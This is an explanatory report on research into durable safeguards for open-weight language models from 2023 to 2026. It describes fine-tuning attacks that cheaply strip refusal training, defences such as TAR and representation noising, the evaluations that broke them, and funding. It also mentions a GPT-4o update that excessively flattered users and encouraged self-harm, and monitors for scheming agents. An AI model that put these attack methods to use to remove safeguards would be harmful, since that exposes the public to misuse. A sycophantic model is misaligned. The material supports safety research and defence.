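# Who Funds and Does Research on Durable AI Safeguards, 2023 to 2026

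## What durable safeguards are and what it takes to build them

A durable safeguard is a protection inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model that stays hard to remove after the developer publishes the model. The term applies to open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually give these models some safety training before release, but other people can remove it quickly and cheaply. Since about 2023, universities, nonprofits, government institutes and companies have looked for protections that are harder to remove. A common claim is that the frontier labs, meaning the companies that train the most capable models (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta), left this research to others. Judging that claim requires some idea of what the research involves, because a small team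 can do part of it on a few rented chips, but another part requires training a whole model from scratch.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and they store what the model has learned.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in this text, and every wrong guess leads to a small correction of its weights. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been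 trained to behave in a particular way.

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, and reward the answers that human raters prefer. At this stage they also train it to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training.

Refusal training does not remove a model's knowledge, most of which comes from pretraining. If the model stops refusing, it can still use that knowledge to answer requests for dangerous instructions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that it leaves almost unchanged. A little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, sometimes even when the training text is harmless.

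### What changes when the weights are public

Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Because every request passes through the company's machines, the company can run classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. It can also watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are, close accounts and undo an update. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

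The developer of a published model cannot take such a step. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the GPT-4o case with that of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Removing a model from a platform will stop many casual users, but copies already on private computers keep working, and nobody can monitor how their owners use them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests AI models and studies their safeguards, wrote in 2026 that a developer's protective options are "lost permanently" on release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would therefore have developers begin their risk analysis before training, while they can still change the training data and the model's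 size.

Some developers publish a content filter along with a model's weights, but this safeguard is removable because whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter. That person can also tamper with the model itself by fine-tuning it or otherwise altering its weights or internal activations. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

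Publishing a model's weights is not always a mistake. Open weights let poorer institutions build on models they couldn't afford to train, let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let outside researchers examine a model in full. But everyone gets the same access, including people who would misuse it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the abilities that worry the frontier labs today may soon be publicly available.

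A table in the UK AI Security Institute's post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (29 August 2025) sorts the methods that remain into model-based methods (inside the weights), scaffolding-based methods (software around the model) and procedural methods (decisions about testing and release). The main ones compare as follows with what a company can do with a hosted model.

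| Method | Company hosts the model | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | | |
| Filtering of training data | Limits what the model knows | Same effect, and no user can simply switch it off |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Matters mainly if customers may fine-tune the model | Necessary, but current methods fail after minutes of retraining |
| Tracing of models and their descendants | Little need, since the company holds the only copy | Helps investigators; users can evade it with some effort |
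| **Scaffolding-based** | | |
| Filters and monitors | Run on every request | Users can disable them; they still prevent accidents and deter the unskilled |
| **Procedural** | | |
| Customer checks and account bans | Enforceable at any time | Possible only before full release |
| Audits with full access to the weights | Useful | Needed, because testing by prompts alone misses the effects of tampering |
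| Release in stages | Company can widen or narrow access | Works until the last stage |
| Withdrawal and replacement | Ends access for everybody | Slows the spread; existing copies remain |

The ratings in the institute's own table are the best guesses of technical researchers on its safeguards team, who considered how effective and robust each method is and how much research it still needs. They judged two methods the most important: filtering training data, to reduce the risk of a release, and full-access audits, to measure that risk. They added that future research could change this judgement. Although the institute had just helped carry out the main experiment on filtering, the choice follows fairly directly from the right-hand column, which shows that most of the other methods depend on the cooperation of the person they are meant to restrain.

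### Three lines of work

Research on durable safeguards falls mostly into tamper-resistant training (together with unlearning), data filtering, and tampering evaluations.

Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model. In unlearning, the researcher collects texts on a hazardous subject and a separate set of ordinary texts, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text sets off internal activity unrelated to what it used to set off, which scrambles the processing of that subject. Other methods simulate harmful changes during training and adjust the weights so that these changes achieve little. A team needs a model (which it can download for free), the two sets of texts, and computing power on the scale of fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues class post-training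 as "moderately" compute-intensive. Some methods need much more computing power than others, and O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method, TAR, out of their comparison because it needed too much and was delicate. The weakness of all these methods is that fine-tuning has so far undone their effects within several hundred steps at most.

In data filtering, the developer removes text on the hazardous subject from the pretraining data before training the model. The reasoning is that a model that can't explain how to build a bomb should be of little use to a bomber, even if it never refuses a question. O'Brien and colleagues, a team from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, filtered data in two stages. A simple program searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 specialist terms. Any document with two or more of them went to a small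 classifier, which judged whether the text dealt with the subject. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge, such as a branch of biology, than for habits of behaviour such as toxic language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists which kinds of capability it works for as an open question.

Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Testing whether it works takes far more, because researchers have to pretrain one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. Each of the team's models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and took about 15,600 chip-hours to train, or five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. Researchers can spend less by using smaller models, but they then have to argue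 that the result would hold for larger ones. A flaw in the filter can also waste a long run, since it may not show up until the end. A related method confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights, so that the developer can remove that part before release. It has the same drawback as filtering, in that it works only during pretraining.

Tampering evaluations test what the other two lines of research produce. The tester modifies the model as an attacker would, then measures how much dangerous capability has appeared. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, testing software from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In two model families, this gap widened as the models grew. An evaluation needs the full weights, suitable test questions and training texts, and enough chips for repeated fine-tuning. Testers need to try more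 than one attack, since a defence may withstand one and fail against the next, but trying every combination of settings would cost too much. The field has no agreed standard, and few developers do this work thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found only one that met all its criteria.

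Testing a defence on an existing model costs far less than testing pretraining data filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full fine-tuning attack on a model from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment takes about ten hours on a single H200, a slightly newer chip, and costs about $50. Pretraining that model took roughly 1,500 times as many chip-hours. A university group with a modest budget could therefore invent a defence for a downloaded model, attack it, and try again the same week, but it could not do this with filtering. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the experiment, gives the cost of pretraining as one reason the effect of filtering on dangerous capabilities went unstudied for so long. Academics and nonprofits struggled to pay for it. Companies had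 the chips and expertise, but competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits discouraged them from revealing how they pretrain their models.

### How researchers measure resistance

Any safeguard fails after enough fine-tuning on enough data, so researchers measure how much work an attacker must do to defeat it, in steps, tokens, computation or money. A step is one update of the model's weights, made after the model processes one batch of text. The token count is the total amount of text processed during fine-tuning.

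An invented example shows how training steps, tokens, time and money relate. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 four-option questions on a hazardous subject. Its developer applies defence A to one copy and defence B to another, and each copy's score falls to 25, no better than guessing. A tester then fine-tunes both copies, using 30,000 tokens per step, on a rented machine that completes 1,000 steps an hour and costs $10 an hour. The copy with defence A returns to 60 after 200 steps, which take 6 million tokens, 12 minutes and $2. The copy with defence B returns to 60 after 8,000 steps, which take 240 million tokens, eight hours and $80. Defence B is forty times as resistant, but it still would not deter anyone with $80, the right texts and some skill.

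The filtered models of 2025 resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, far more than any defence added after training. Yet Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable texts and knows how to fine-tune a model. For some attackers, getting the texts and the skill may be the main obstacle. EleutherAI claims only that filtering is tamper-resistant, not that it is tamper-robust, and hopes that resistance is enough against people who are short of data. Casper and colleagues are less sure that collecting the data would delay attackers for long.

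Figures from different studies may not be directly comparable, because a step in one experiment may cover far more text than a step in another, and each step takes more compute on a larger model. Researchers also disagree about when a capability counts as restored. Maiwald and colleagues stop measuring when the filtered model performs as well as its unfiltered counterpart, but an attacker may be satisfied with less.

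A larger problem is that the count depends on the attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance as the number of updates the fastest attack in a specified family needs to reach a set level of performance. Testers can only report the fastest attack they tried, so a published figure may overstate how long the safeguard would last against a faster one. Teams that build post-training defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues know of none that lasted beyond several hundred steps once other researchers attacked it.

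## 2023 and 2024: universities and nonprofits find the weakness and build the first defences

Since this research began, the resistance one team reports has differed from the resistance other teams measure. In October 2023, three groups published evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning removes the refusal training from open-weight models. Researchers at universities and nonprofits then built the first defences for chat models. By the end of 2024, other researchers, a few from frontier labs, had found weaknesses in those defences too.

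### Refusal training comes off cheaply

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, compared an open model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, with a closed one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API without holding the weights. The team collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were rated 5 for 1.8% of the requests, and Llama's for 0.3%. After training on ten harmful examples, the figures were 88.8% and 50%. With a hundred examples, Llama reached 80%. Training on the ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five steps on Llama, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

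The training examples did not have to be harmful. Ten examples with no toxic content, none of which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. Even one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers for making models more helpful, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A business that adapts a chat model for its customers could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

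The team also tried countermeasures. Mixing a hundred examples of safe behaviour with the hundred harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23%, but only a company that hosts its model can require such a mixture. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI their results before publication and called for more investment in pretraining models with safety mechanisms that are difficult to remove.

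Models from other developers had the same weakness as Meta's and OpenAI's. A team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested eight chat models from five organisations, including the Shanghai laboratory's own InternLM, in *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples, which took about one hour on one chip, and then asked 200 questions from categories that the examples did not cover. The original models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the altered models to at least 98%. The models' general abilities hardly changed. For example, the average score of Llama-2-13B-Chat on six standard tests fell from 55.8 to 55.1.

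The altered Llama also gave forbidden answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, although all the examples were in English. A hundred English examples are very unlikely to have taught the model what to write in Chinese, so it probably drew on knowledge that refusal training had left in place.

Both teams had worked on fairly small models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest version of Llama 2, which was the most capable open-weight model at its release. Rogers-Smith and Ladish worked at the nonprofit Palisade Research, and Lermen had no affiliation. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuning used one chip and cost less than $200. Of 783 harmful requests,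 the original model refused 744 and the altered model refused five. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the altered model scored 63%, one point more than the original.

Lermen and colleagues kept their altered weights, training data and the details of their method private. They pointed out that Meta's Llama 2 paper described the company's safety training and testing at length but did not discuss the possibility that someone might remove the safety training by fine-tuning.

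The cost of removing safety training soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that the process took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The result fits into a small file that other people can add to their own copies of the model without paying to repeat the process.

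The three 2023 papers already named the remedies that researchers would pursue over the next three years. Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both suggested filtering the training data. Lermen and colleagues thought this might help somewhat, but not with knowledge that has both good and bad uses. All three papers also cited a Stanford University experiment with models that resist harmful fine-tuning. Researchers took up this idea first because testing it took far fewer resources than testing filtering.

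### The first defences

The Stanford experiment predated the attacks. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argued that licences, access agreements and export controls offer little protection once a model's weights are in circulation. Meta gave the first Llama's weights only to approved applicants, but they leaked in 2023, which supported this argument. The Stanford team wanted a last line of defence inside the weights that would make a pretrained model no more useful to a wrongdoer than an untrained one.

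They measured this by taking the best score an attacker can reach on the harmful task by fine-tuning the protected model on a given number of examples, and subtracting the best score the attacker can reach by training a model with random weights on the same examples. If the difference is zero or less, pretraining has given the attacker no advantage.

In each round of training, their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for the harmful task. It then changes the model's starting weights so that the same attack would have worked less well. A second term in the training objective preserves the model's performance on a permitted task.

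The team tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise a person's profession but resist being fine-tuned to guess the person's gender. For the gender task, they replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their". The attacker could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and keep the best. Even so, the protected model did about as badly at guessing gender as a model with random weights, and it still recognised professions well. An older technique, which removes information from a model without simulating any fine-tuning, gave no protection. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attackers who took up to 1,000.

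This was still far from protecting a chatbot. The model was tiny, the harm was a single classification task, and the developer had to know about the harm beforehand and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues themselves warned that people might trust the mechanism too much.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to defend a full chat model. They set four conditions for success. An attacker should need more training steps than they have the resources to run, and the model should keep its useful abilities. The protection should also hold against harmful examples the defender has never seen, and other people should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

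Representation noising trains a model towards three goals at once. It makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, keeps it good at predicting harmless text, and pushes the internal activations that harmful text produces towards random noise. The third goal is needed because a model can stop writing harmful text while its inner layers still hold most of the information needed to produce it, so that only a little fine-tuning would bring the behaviour back.

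In the reported results, fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful questions and answers raised the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat's harmfulness score, as rated by a classifier, from 0.05 to about 0.73, while the defended model stayed at 0.12 or 0.13. The defence lowered the model's MMLU score by one point, and the model could still be trained on harmless tasks. The defence also seemed to work for the intended reason, because the protection disappeared when the team left the first ten layers of the network unchanged. This suggests that changing only the layers near the output is not enough.

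Rosati and colleagues reported that more forceful fine-tuning with more data could still defeat the defence, as could fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different dataset. Training against harmful answers also gave no protection against fine-tuning for toxic language. This is a serious problem because a developer will rarely know what data an attacker will use.

A rival team, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), found the defence even weaker. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they ran five fine-tuning attacks on it and then tried a standard set of harmful requests. On average, 74.5% of the requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary Llama 3 chat model after the same attacks. The comparison is rough because the two models were of different generations, but it gives no sign that the defence offered useful protection against these attacks.

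### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues developed their own defence, TAR (tampering attack resistance), which applied the simulated attacker from the Stanford experiment to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters.

Their main benchmark was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The questions leave out directly hazardous information and test the expert knowledge around it, on the assumption that a model without that knowledge would also lack the hazardous information. Guessing gives a score of 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues published WMDP in 2024 along with an unlearning method called RMU, which both the builders and the critics of later defences used for comparison.

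TAR proceeds as follows:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this means training the model until hazardous text sets off random internal activity. The model now does badly on the subject, but brief fine-tuning would restore its knowledge.
2. The training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps on data that an attacker might use.
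3. At intervals during this attack, the program checks how the altered model handles hazardous text and calculates which change to its weights would make the attack less successful.
4. The program returns to the weights from before the attack and applies the change there. This is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every starting weight through all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model of this size.
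5. In the same update, the program corrects for damage to ordinary ability. It keeps the model good at predicting harmless text and keeps its internal activity on that text close to what it was.
6. The program repeats the simulated attack on the updated model, for 750 rounds in all.

Training minimises a weighted sum, *a* × *T* + *b* × *R*, where *T* measures how well the simulated attacks succeed on average and *R* measures the loss of ordinary ability. The developer chooses the weights *a* and *b*. For biosecurity and cybersecurity, the team set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1, which puts most of the emphasis on resisting attacks.

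The definition of *T* made a great difference. The Stanford method was designed to maximise the attacker's prediction error. In a large language model, the error rose during the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so an attacker only had to keep going. TAR instead trains the model to be uncertain after the simulated attack, with its predictions for the next token of hazardous text spread as evenly as possible over its vocabulary. With this target, the attacker's error stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

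The team then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. The table gives average scores, in per cent, from the paper's revised version. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, leaving out subjects related to the hazard.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, no defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU before attack | 31.2 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
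| RMU after attack | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| General knowledge, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge with TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The attacks undid most of what RMU had achieved, while TAR's scores stayed fairly close to guessing. But the protected models scored 10.6 points lower on general knowledge on average. In the biosecurity case the loss was 12.6 points, about 30% of the model's original margin above chance. Few companies would release a model with that loss if competitors offered the undamaged version. A smaller weight on resistance (*a* = 1) restored general knowledge to 62.5%, but the biosecurity score after attack was then 39.9%.

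TAR helped much less with refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful requests still succeeded against the protected model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Refusals may be harder to protect because a model can relearn a willingness to answer more easily than expert knowledge.

During development, an early version of the method failed against one kind of attack, which restored the biosecurity score to 58.7%. The team added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulations, and the score after the full 500-step attack dropped to 29.7%. They concluded that developers can fix such weaknesses. They also found that resistance varied against some attacks unlike those in training, so developers have to anticipate an attack, or at least something similar.

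Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on economics texts, and the models improved at economics without regaining much hazardous knowledge. But if the new data contained hazardous text, the model's ordinary abilities could suffer too. The team considered this acceptable for attackers, but acknowledged that it might make TAR harder to use for people whose data contained such text by accident.

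### What the tests of 2024 found

In the autumn of 2024, two groups asked whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and Princeton University fine-tuned models that had undergone RMU on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects. This recovered most of the hazardous capability. Since the examples contained none of the missing knowledge, it must still have been in the weights.

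Łucki and colleagues also re-examined jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Earlier work had reported that jailbreaks failed against unlearning, but the team found that some succeeded when applied carefully. They questioned whether unlearning had any real advantage over ordinary safety training.

An attacker would more likely use text on the hazardous subject itself. If the model then answers correctly, it is harder to tell whether it recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the new text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that separates these two cases. Deeb was at Harvard University and in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Roger listed Anthropic as his affiliation.

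For example, suppose a developer trains a model to forget the founding years of 1,000 companies. The tester fine-tunes the model on 800 of the years and asks about the other 200. One company's founding year can't be worked out from another's, so if the model does much better than guessing, it must still have had the information. When Deeb and Roger applied this test to current unlearning methods, fine-tuning brought back 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. At that rate, a model that answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly before unlearning would answer about 70 correctly after fine-tuning.

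They also found that a convenient test of unlearning used by other researchers may make a method look more robust than it is against knowledge from pretraining, which is the knowledge that matters for weapons. In this test, researchers teach a model some new facts by fine-tuning and then see whether the method can remove them.

RMU had failed under fine-tuning, but newer methods such as TAR were designed to resist it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first published in December 2024, examined these newer defences in several case studies. It found that TAR's resistance to attacks of 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. That order is normally random, so an attacker who failed once could shuffle the examples and try again. The published TAR model was also vulnerable to certain prompts, even without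 fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the examples mattered and explained both problems in a revised version of their paper. The first arose because Hugging Face software used its default random seed instead of the seeds they had set, so their test attacks presented the examples only in orders that had already occurred during TAR's training. After they corrected the error, resistance held at 500 steps but varied at 1,000, and they reran their main tests with several different orders. The prompting weakness arose because the data they had used to preserve ordinary ability contained a lot of hazardous material. After they cleaned the data and trained new models, the weakness no longer appeared.

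The reply was constructive, but it left TAR with a narrower claim, that it resists 500 steps of fine-tuning. The defenders chose that limit themselves, and a real attacker can keep going. Fixing the prompting weakness also did not show that TAR could stop other kinds of attack, since its training prepares a model only for fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) later reported success rates of 16% to 96% for attacks that did not fine-tune the protected models.

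Two ordinary errors, a default setting and an unclean dataset, had made a defence look better than it was, even in a paper with 15 authors and an unusually large set of attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions developers and policymakers against relying too heavily on current versions of such methods. This mattered particularly to policymakers because some were considering whether to hold developers liable for what others do with their models. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves argued that a developer who neglects reasonable precautions may already be liable under American law. If courts or regulators accepted a safeguard as a reasonable precaution, an inflated test result could shield the developer from liability for harm the safeguard failed to prevent.

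### Who did the work and who paid for it

Five of these papers name their sources of money or computing power in their acknowledgements.

| Paper | Authors' institutions | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues, 2022 | Stanford | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship; Knight-Hennessy fellowship; two authors were fellows of CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research, Stanford | US National Science Foundation; US Army and Navy research programmes; Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship; Schmidt DataX; Amazon–Virginia Tech Initiative; Commonwealth Cyber Initiative; Princeton fellowships and the Princeton E-affiliates award; API credits from OpenAI |
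| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Palisade Research; one author unaffiliated | Computing from the Center for AI Safety |
| Rosati and colleagues, 2024 | Dalhousie, CISPA Helmholtz Center, Swarthmore, Warwick, Toronto, Vijil, Vector Institute | Killam foundation; Vector Institute; Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council; Canada Foundation for Innovation; Research Nova Scotia; a Canada CIFAR chair; German Federal Ministry of Education and Research; computing from ACENET and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada |
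| Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024 | Lapis Labs, Illinois, UC San Diego, UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Chicago, Gray Swan AI, Center for AI Safety | Computing from the Center for AI Safety, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, the Illinois Campus Cluster and ACCESS, a programme of the National Science Foundation |

Most of this looks like general support for researchers: fellowships, early-career awards, research-council grants and time on shared computers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears twice, both times because Peter Henderson held one of its fellowships. The sums cannot have been large by industry standards, since TAR, the most demanding of the three defences, ran on eight chips.

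The Center for AI Safety played a larger part than any other organisation. It provided computing power to the team that stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 and to the team that built TAR. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, and at least six other people co-wrote both the WMDP paper, which introduced the benchmark and the leading unlearning method, and the TAR paper, which introduced a defence that outperformed that method.

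The critics also had close ties to the people building the defences. Henderson had led the work on self-destructing models and later moved from Stanford to Princeton. He co-authored the 2023 fine-tuning study, the attack on unlearning by Łucki and colleagues, and the durability study that exposed TAR's problems. The TAR team thanked him and four of his co-authors on the durability study for useful discussions. These connections may help explain why the corrections came quickly and with little quarrelling.

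Frontier labs contributed mainly to testing safeguards. Besides Roger at Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Milad Nasr, who co-wrote the durability study, worked at Google DeepMind at the time. OpenAI supplied credits for the 2023 study that broke its own model's safeguards, and a Meta employee commented on that study's categories of harm. None of the three defence papers listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues, including Henderson, Hendrycks and Frank Rudzicz of the representation noising team, still described research on safety tools specific to open-weight models as limited.

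## 2024 to 2026: what grant-makers asked for and paid for

Most support for the early defences was general funding that researchers chose to spend on this problem. In mid-2024, grant-makers began to mention the problem in public calls for proposals. These calls show what funders were willing to pay for, but there is much less information about what they actually funded. Between June 2024 and July 2026, four American programmes and two British ones offered money that could have gone to durable safeguards. The AI Safety Fund, which frontier labs helped to finance, asked for them most directly, but none of the projects it later announced has tamper resistance, unlearning or data filtering in its title.

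### CSET asks for better ways to release a model

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a grant programme for technical questions about AI and national security. CSET's *Call for Research Ideas*, with a first deadline of 3 July 2024, offered up to $750,000 a project for tools that would help people decide how to release a new, highly capable model. The lead researcher had to work at a university or nonprofit research organisation.

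CSET thought developers had few agreed practices for such decisions. Much of the thinking happened inside companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, where policymakers and the public could not examine it. Publicly available tools would help outsiders hold these companies to account, and would also help developers with less money.

CSET put durable safeguards under one of the call's three headings, for work on releases between fully open and fully closed. It wanted to know which arrangements could offer some of the benefits of both. It cited the Stanford experiment with self-destructing models, the paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark, and research on remote audits and on ways to let people use a model without giving them a copy. It also pointed out that the companies with safety policies linking precautions to a model's capabilities did not plan to publish their weights, so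 those policies gave no guidance on when publishing weights is responsible.

A team with a new defence could therefore have applied, but it would have competed with proposals for risk frameworks, auditing prototypes and monitoring tools. The largest grant would have covered the $476,000 computing contract for *Deep Ignorance*, with money left for salaries. Some later programmes did not offer enough for both. CSET planned to choose the winners by 4 October 2024. The call set no total budget, and it is unclear how much money, if any, went to durable safeguards.

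### The AI Safety Fund asks for tamper resistance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the four companies contributed to a research fund of more than $10 million, established that October. Other donors included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum gives no breakdown by donor, so the four companies' share is unclear.

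The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants, in April 2024, was for researchers it had approached. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes projects to evaluate and benchmark frontier models, with funding limited to research on deployed versions. This condition suited testing much better than defence, because building a defence means changing the model or training a new one. The fund also paid for tests of dangerous biological knowledge, including the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* explained in June 2025 that this test assesses whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work with viruses.

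In November 2024 the AI Safety Fund opened a second round to all applicants. Its request for proposals on biosecurity, *RFP* (2024), listed six suggested topics, two of them on durable safeguards. The first was removing hazardous biological knowledge so that neither fine-tuning nor adversarial prompts can recover it. The second was developing "tamper-resistant models with biosecurity guardrails that cannot be easily bypassed". The fund referred applicants to the WMDP paper, TAR, and Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning, all of which had appeared earlier that year.

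The AI Safety Fund did not extend this request to cybersecurity, although Tamirisa and colleagues had already tried one method, TAR, on cybersecurity knowledge. The fund's *RFP* (2024) for that field instead suggested research on what AI systems can do in an attack, how much they help human attackers, whether they can deceive people, and how the threat will develop.

Grants in the two fields would run from $350,000 to $600,000 and last no more than a year. The fund initially aimed to support eight to ten projects across both, which implies a budget between $2.8 million and $6 million. These terms suited defences added after training, because a team could download a strong open model and start work at once. They were a poor fit for data filtering, since the computing for *Deep Ignorance* alone would have cost about four-fifths of the largest grant. Projects also had to concern frontier models,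 or their applications and related biological tools. The Forum defines frontier models as general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least a year. A small language model pretrained for an experiment would hardly have qualified as a frontier model.

In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients of grants totaling more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals, which also included responses to calls on AI agents and synthetic content. Among the recipients, the California Institute of Technology would work on detecting biological threats, the company Faculty AI on automated red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for biosecurity, and Morgan State University on how much AI helps people in cybersecurity operations. Apollo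 Research, a safety lab, would build monitors for AI agents that might scheme against their users.

The award to FAR.AI may be an exception. Its title, *Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models*, resembles the name and purpose of FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit, which compares a model with and without its safeguards. If the grant paid for that kind of work, one of the 11 awards went to a tampering evaluation. But titles are weak evidence, and a red-teaming project could also include fine-tuning attacks. No award was plainly for building a durable safeguard, although the fund had asked for one. Without the rejected proposals, nobody can tell whether the reviewers preferred other subjects or received few good applications on this one.

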